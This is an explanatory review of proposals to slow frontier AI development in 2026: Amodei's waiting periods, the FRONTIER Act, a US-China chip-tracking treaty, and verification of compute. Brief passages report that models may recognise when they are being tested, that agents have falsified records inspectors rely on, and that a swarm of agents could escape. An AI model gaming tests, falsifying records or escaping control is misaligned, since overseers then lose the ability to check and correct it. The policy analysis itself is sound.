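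Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI developers to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he wants the driver to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would add at most 84 days. The waits Amodei wants from Congress would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

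These totals would be accurate only if research stopped during each wait. A company could continue its research with its previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. Someone would also have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. His main complaint is that much of the rest of the plan lacks "teeth." He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and he cannot see how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another that it treats as the real one.

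He makes the same complaint about testing, since the major developers already test their models and invite outsiders to do so. The power to block training seems to be at least a partial answer. But officials would need to know how much risk is unacceptable, and if a model passed its tests, they might not have good grounds to block training, even though the model may be able to recognise when it is being tested.

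Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A pause that bound authoritarian states would answer Amodei's worry that they might build AI first. His only remaining reasons against it would be his belief that companies can build AI safely and his wish not to lose its benefits. Mowshowitz does not think Amodei has justified that belief.

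### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep their lead. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs and more to its competitors'. The American Conservative expects heavy regulation to crush new companies that lack the money to comply. Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

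Amodei replied to a similar charge in a post on X that it is a false choice to say AI must either be handed to a few companies and politicians through regulation or be distributed widely. He wrote that many people outside Silicon Valley think regulation constrains corporate power and benefits ordinary people, though he does not entirely share that view either.

Any common rule would raise costs for companies that do not already follow it, because it is meant to impose on careless companies a delay that careful ones accept. A proposal that required nothing new of Anthropic would be a better sign of self-interest. Amodei's proposed waiting period is at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted, which is some evidence against the charge. But Anthropic is also among the companies best able to afford a delay and a large compliance department, so the charge could still be partly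 right.

Lawmakers can spare small companies by setting thresholds, as the main federal bill does. The FRONTIER Act would apply its strictest duties to developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on development, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Lighter duties would apply above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, which is still far beyond a small start-up.

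However, the revenue thresholds would let a well-funded project escape both sets of duties if it sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Such a project might be the rival a careful company should fear most, because it would have no customers to lose and no product for outsiders to test.

### The FRONTIER Act

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier of its choice and give the verifier access to its operations and records. Every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management and safeguards were adequate, and send its conclusions to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not withhold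 a bad result. A verifier that was too lenient might presumably lose its licence. But the government would need some further power to act on a bad report.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards and would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. Under the revision, stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

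In early December the revision existed only as an outline. Obernolte had told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill might be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so she would have to reintroduce hers. Her party will control both chambers, which should help it pass, but Trump could veto it.

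Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a more radical plan. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could do about a dangerous training run |
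|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing that anyone could enforce |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | Require published safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Produce a yearly report on the developer's compliance |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Keep the finished model off the European market, with much less power over training |
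| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Bill in the House | Produce a verifier's report every six months |
| FRONTIER Act as revised | Outline | Let officials order better safeguards, which might delay the run |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline | Let inspectors order a shutdown |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Let officials block the run, and delay the use of a new model to build the next |

Every American measure in the table that could delay a training run is still an outline or a proposal. Even if Congress passed the strongest of them in 2027, it would bind American companies and leave open what a project in China might do during the delay.

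### Plan A's agreement between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project designed Plan A's treaty for governments that expect each other to cheat. It would begin with the United States and China and later take in every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. These are the main steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Astral Codex Ten thinks this would be easy, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design them.
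2. They establish where all the existing chips are.
3. They move the chips into secure data centres that both sides can audit, and put new chips there too. Companies then work under the total research transparency described earlier.
4. In the early 2030s, companies quickly build more capable systems. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as human geniuses and use the time for alignment research.
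5. They then put millions of these systems to work. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Rodriguez and Cox also planned for the agreement to collapse. Each side would hold kill switches for data centres that the other had built since the deal, or the new data centres would be built on neutral ground, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. They explain that either side could then destroy the other's new computers without killing anyone or starting a third world war. Neither could use the years of cooperation to stockpile chips and then leave the agreement with them.

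A government that joined an agreement would give up the option of a dash to superintelligence, so it would want to know that nobody else had kept it. Inspectors would have to detect chips hidden outside the declared data centres, forbidden work inside those centres, and research that needs few chips.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. Using the remaining 1.5% to catch up would be slow. If an open project needed 60 days on a tenth of the world's AI chips for a training run, even a covert project with all the untracked chips would need 400 days for the same run. Published research would help the covert project, but its rivals could use the same research on far more chips.

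That gap would not protect anyone forever. If the world's computing power doubled every year and the untracked share stayed at 1.5%, then after six years the hidden chips would have almost as much power as all the world's AI chips have today. In the long run, jointly controlling new chips therefore matters more than searching for old ones. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for someone to assemble enough untrackable computing power for a dangerous project. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that much depends on the assumption that dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce chips.

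Finding the existing chips may also be harder than the plan implies. US officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist only in November 2026. The same month, the department addressed a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in other countries. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. But the US enforces export controls without China's help, and often against its wishes. Under Plan A, China would have agreed to declare its chips, and inspectors could compare its declaration with the manufacturers' sales records.

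In a declared data centre, the hard part is telling what the chips are doing. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a data centre that is training its own successor looks from outside like one that is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would need equipment on site. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost under $10 billion and that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap by this industry's standards.

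The tools do not exist yet, and *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that they will take one to two years to develop. That is soon enough if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If it would instead arrive within a year, as Cotra's naive extrapolation suggests, the tools would come too late unless both countries first stopped their largest training runs without a way to verify that the other had stopped.

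Research that needs few chips is the hardest to police. Plan A would mostly publish it instead of trying to keep it secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation in any training run, track chips and verify their use, much as in Plan A, but also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A ban would leave a covert project with less published research to use. But inspectors would have to look for people with ideas and ordinary computers, and these are much easier to hide than a data centre.

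### Cheating on a speed limit

The third step in Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. He describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. His model for it is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

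*The New Indian Express* objects that nothing can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. It notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground because the other side could not reliably detect them there.

The objection is strong against a limit on how quickly AI may improve. It is weaker against a waiting period, since inspectors would only need to establish when a company finished training a model and how it used the model afterwards. Evaluators inside the company could check this in its records. But they would have to work inside Chinese companies as well as American ones, and agents have already falsified some of the records such an inspection would rely on. A company could also train a finished model a little more and claim it was not finished.

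### What the two governments say

The US government has refused to slow down. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He has also said that "whoever wins AI, wins." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." A government that believes this has little reason to give up its lead for safety. In a model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, cited by *The New Indian Express*, a larger prize for the winner reduces the room for agreement more than any other factor.

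Chinese state media were hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, which saw Amodei's call as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants both a slowdown and stricter controls on chip exports to China. Lawmakers in Congress were also trying to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China.

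Amodei argues that the chip controls give democracies enough of a lead to slow down safely. In the KU Leuven model, however, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. *The New Indian Express* complains that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Of the two main proposals, Amodei's would require China to accept that it will stay behind, while Plan A would require the United States to accept something close to a tie. Astral Codex Ten argues that China should welcome Plan A because China is currently losing. China might therefore sign it, but American officials would have to want it too, and their public statements suggest that they do not.

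The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing prefers to call the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. When Amodei applauded the White House's progress with China at the end of November, he mentioned only the incident hotline and efforts to encourage further cooperation. One government could use such a channel to warn the other that a swarm of agents had escaped, but neither has promised to delay a training run that might produce such a swarm.
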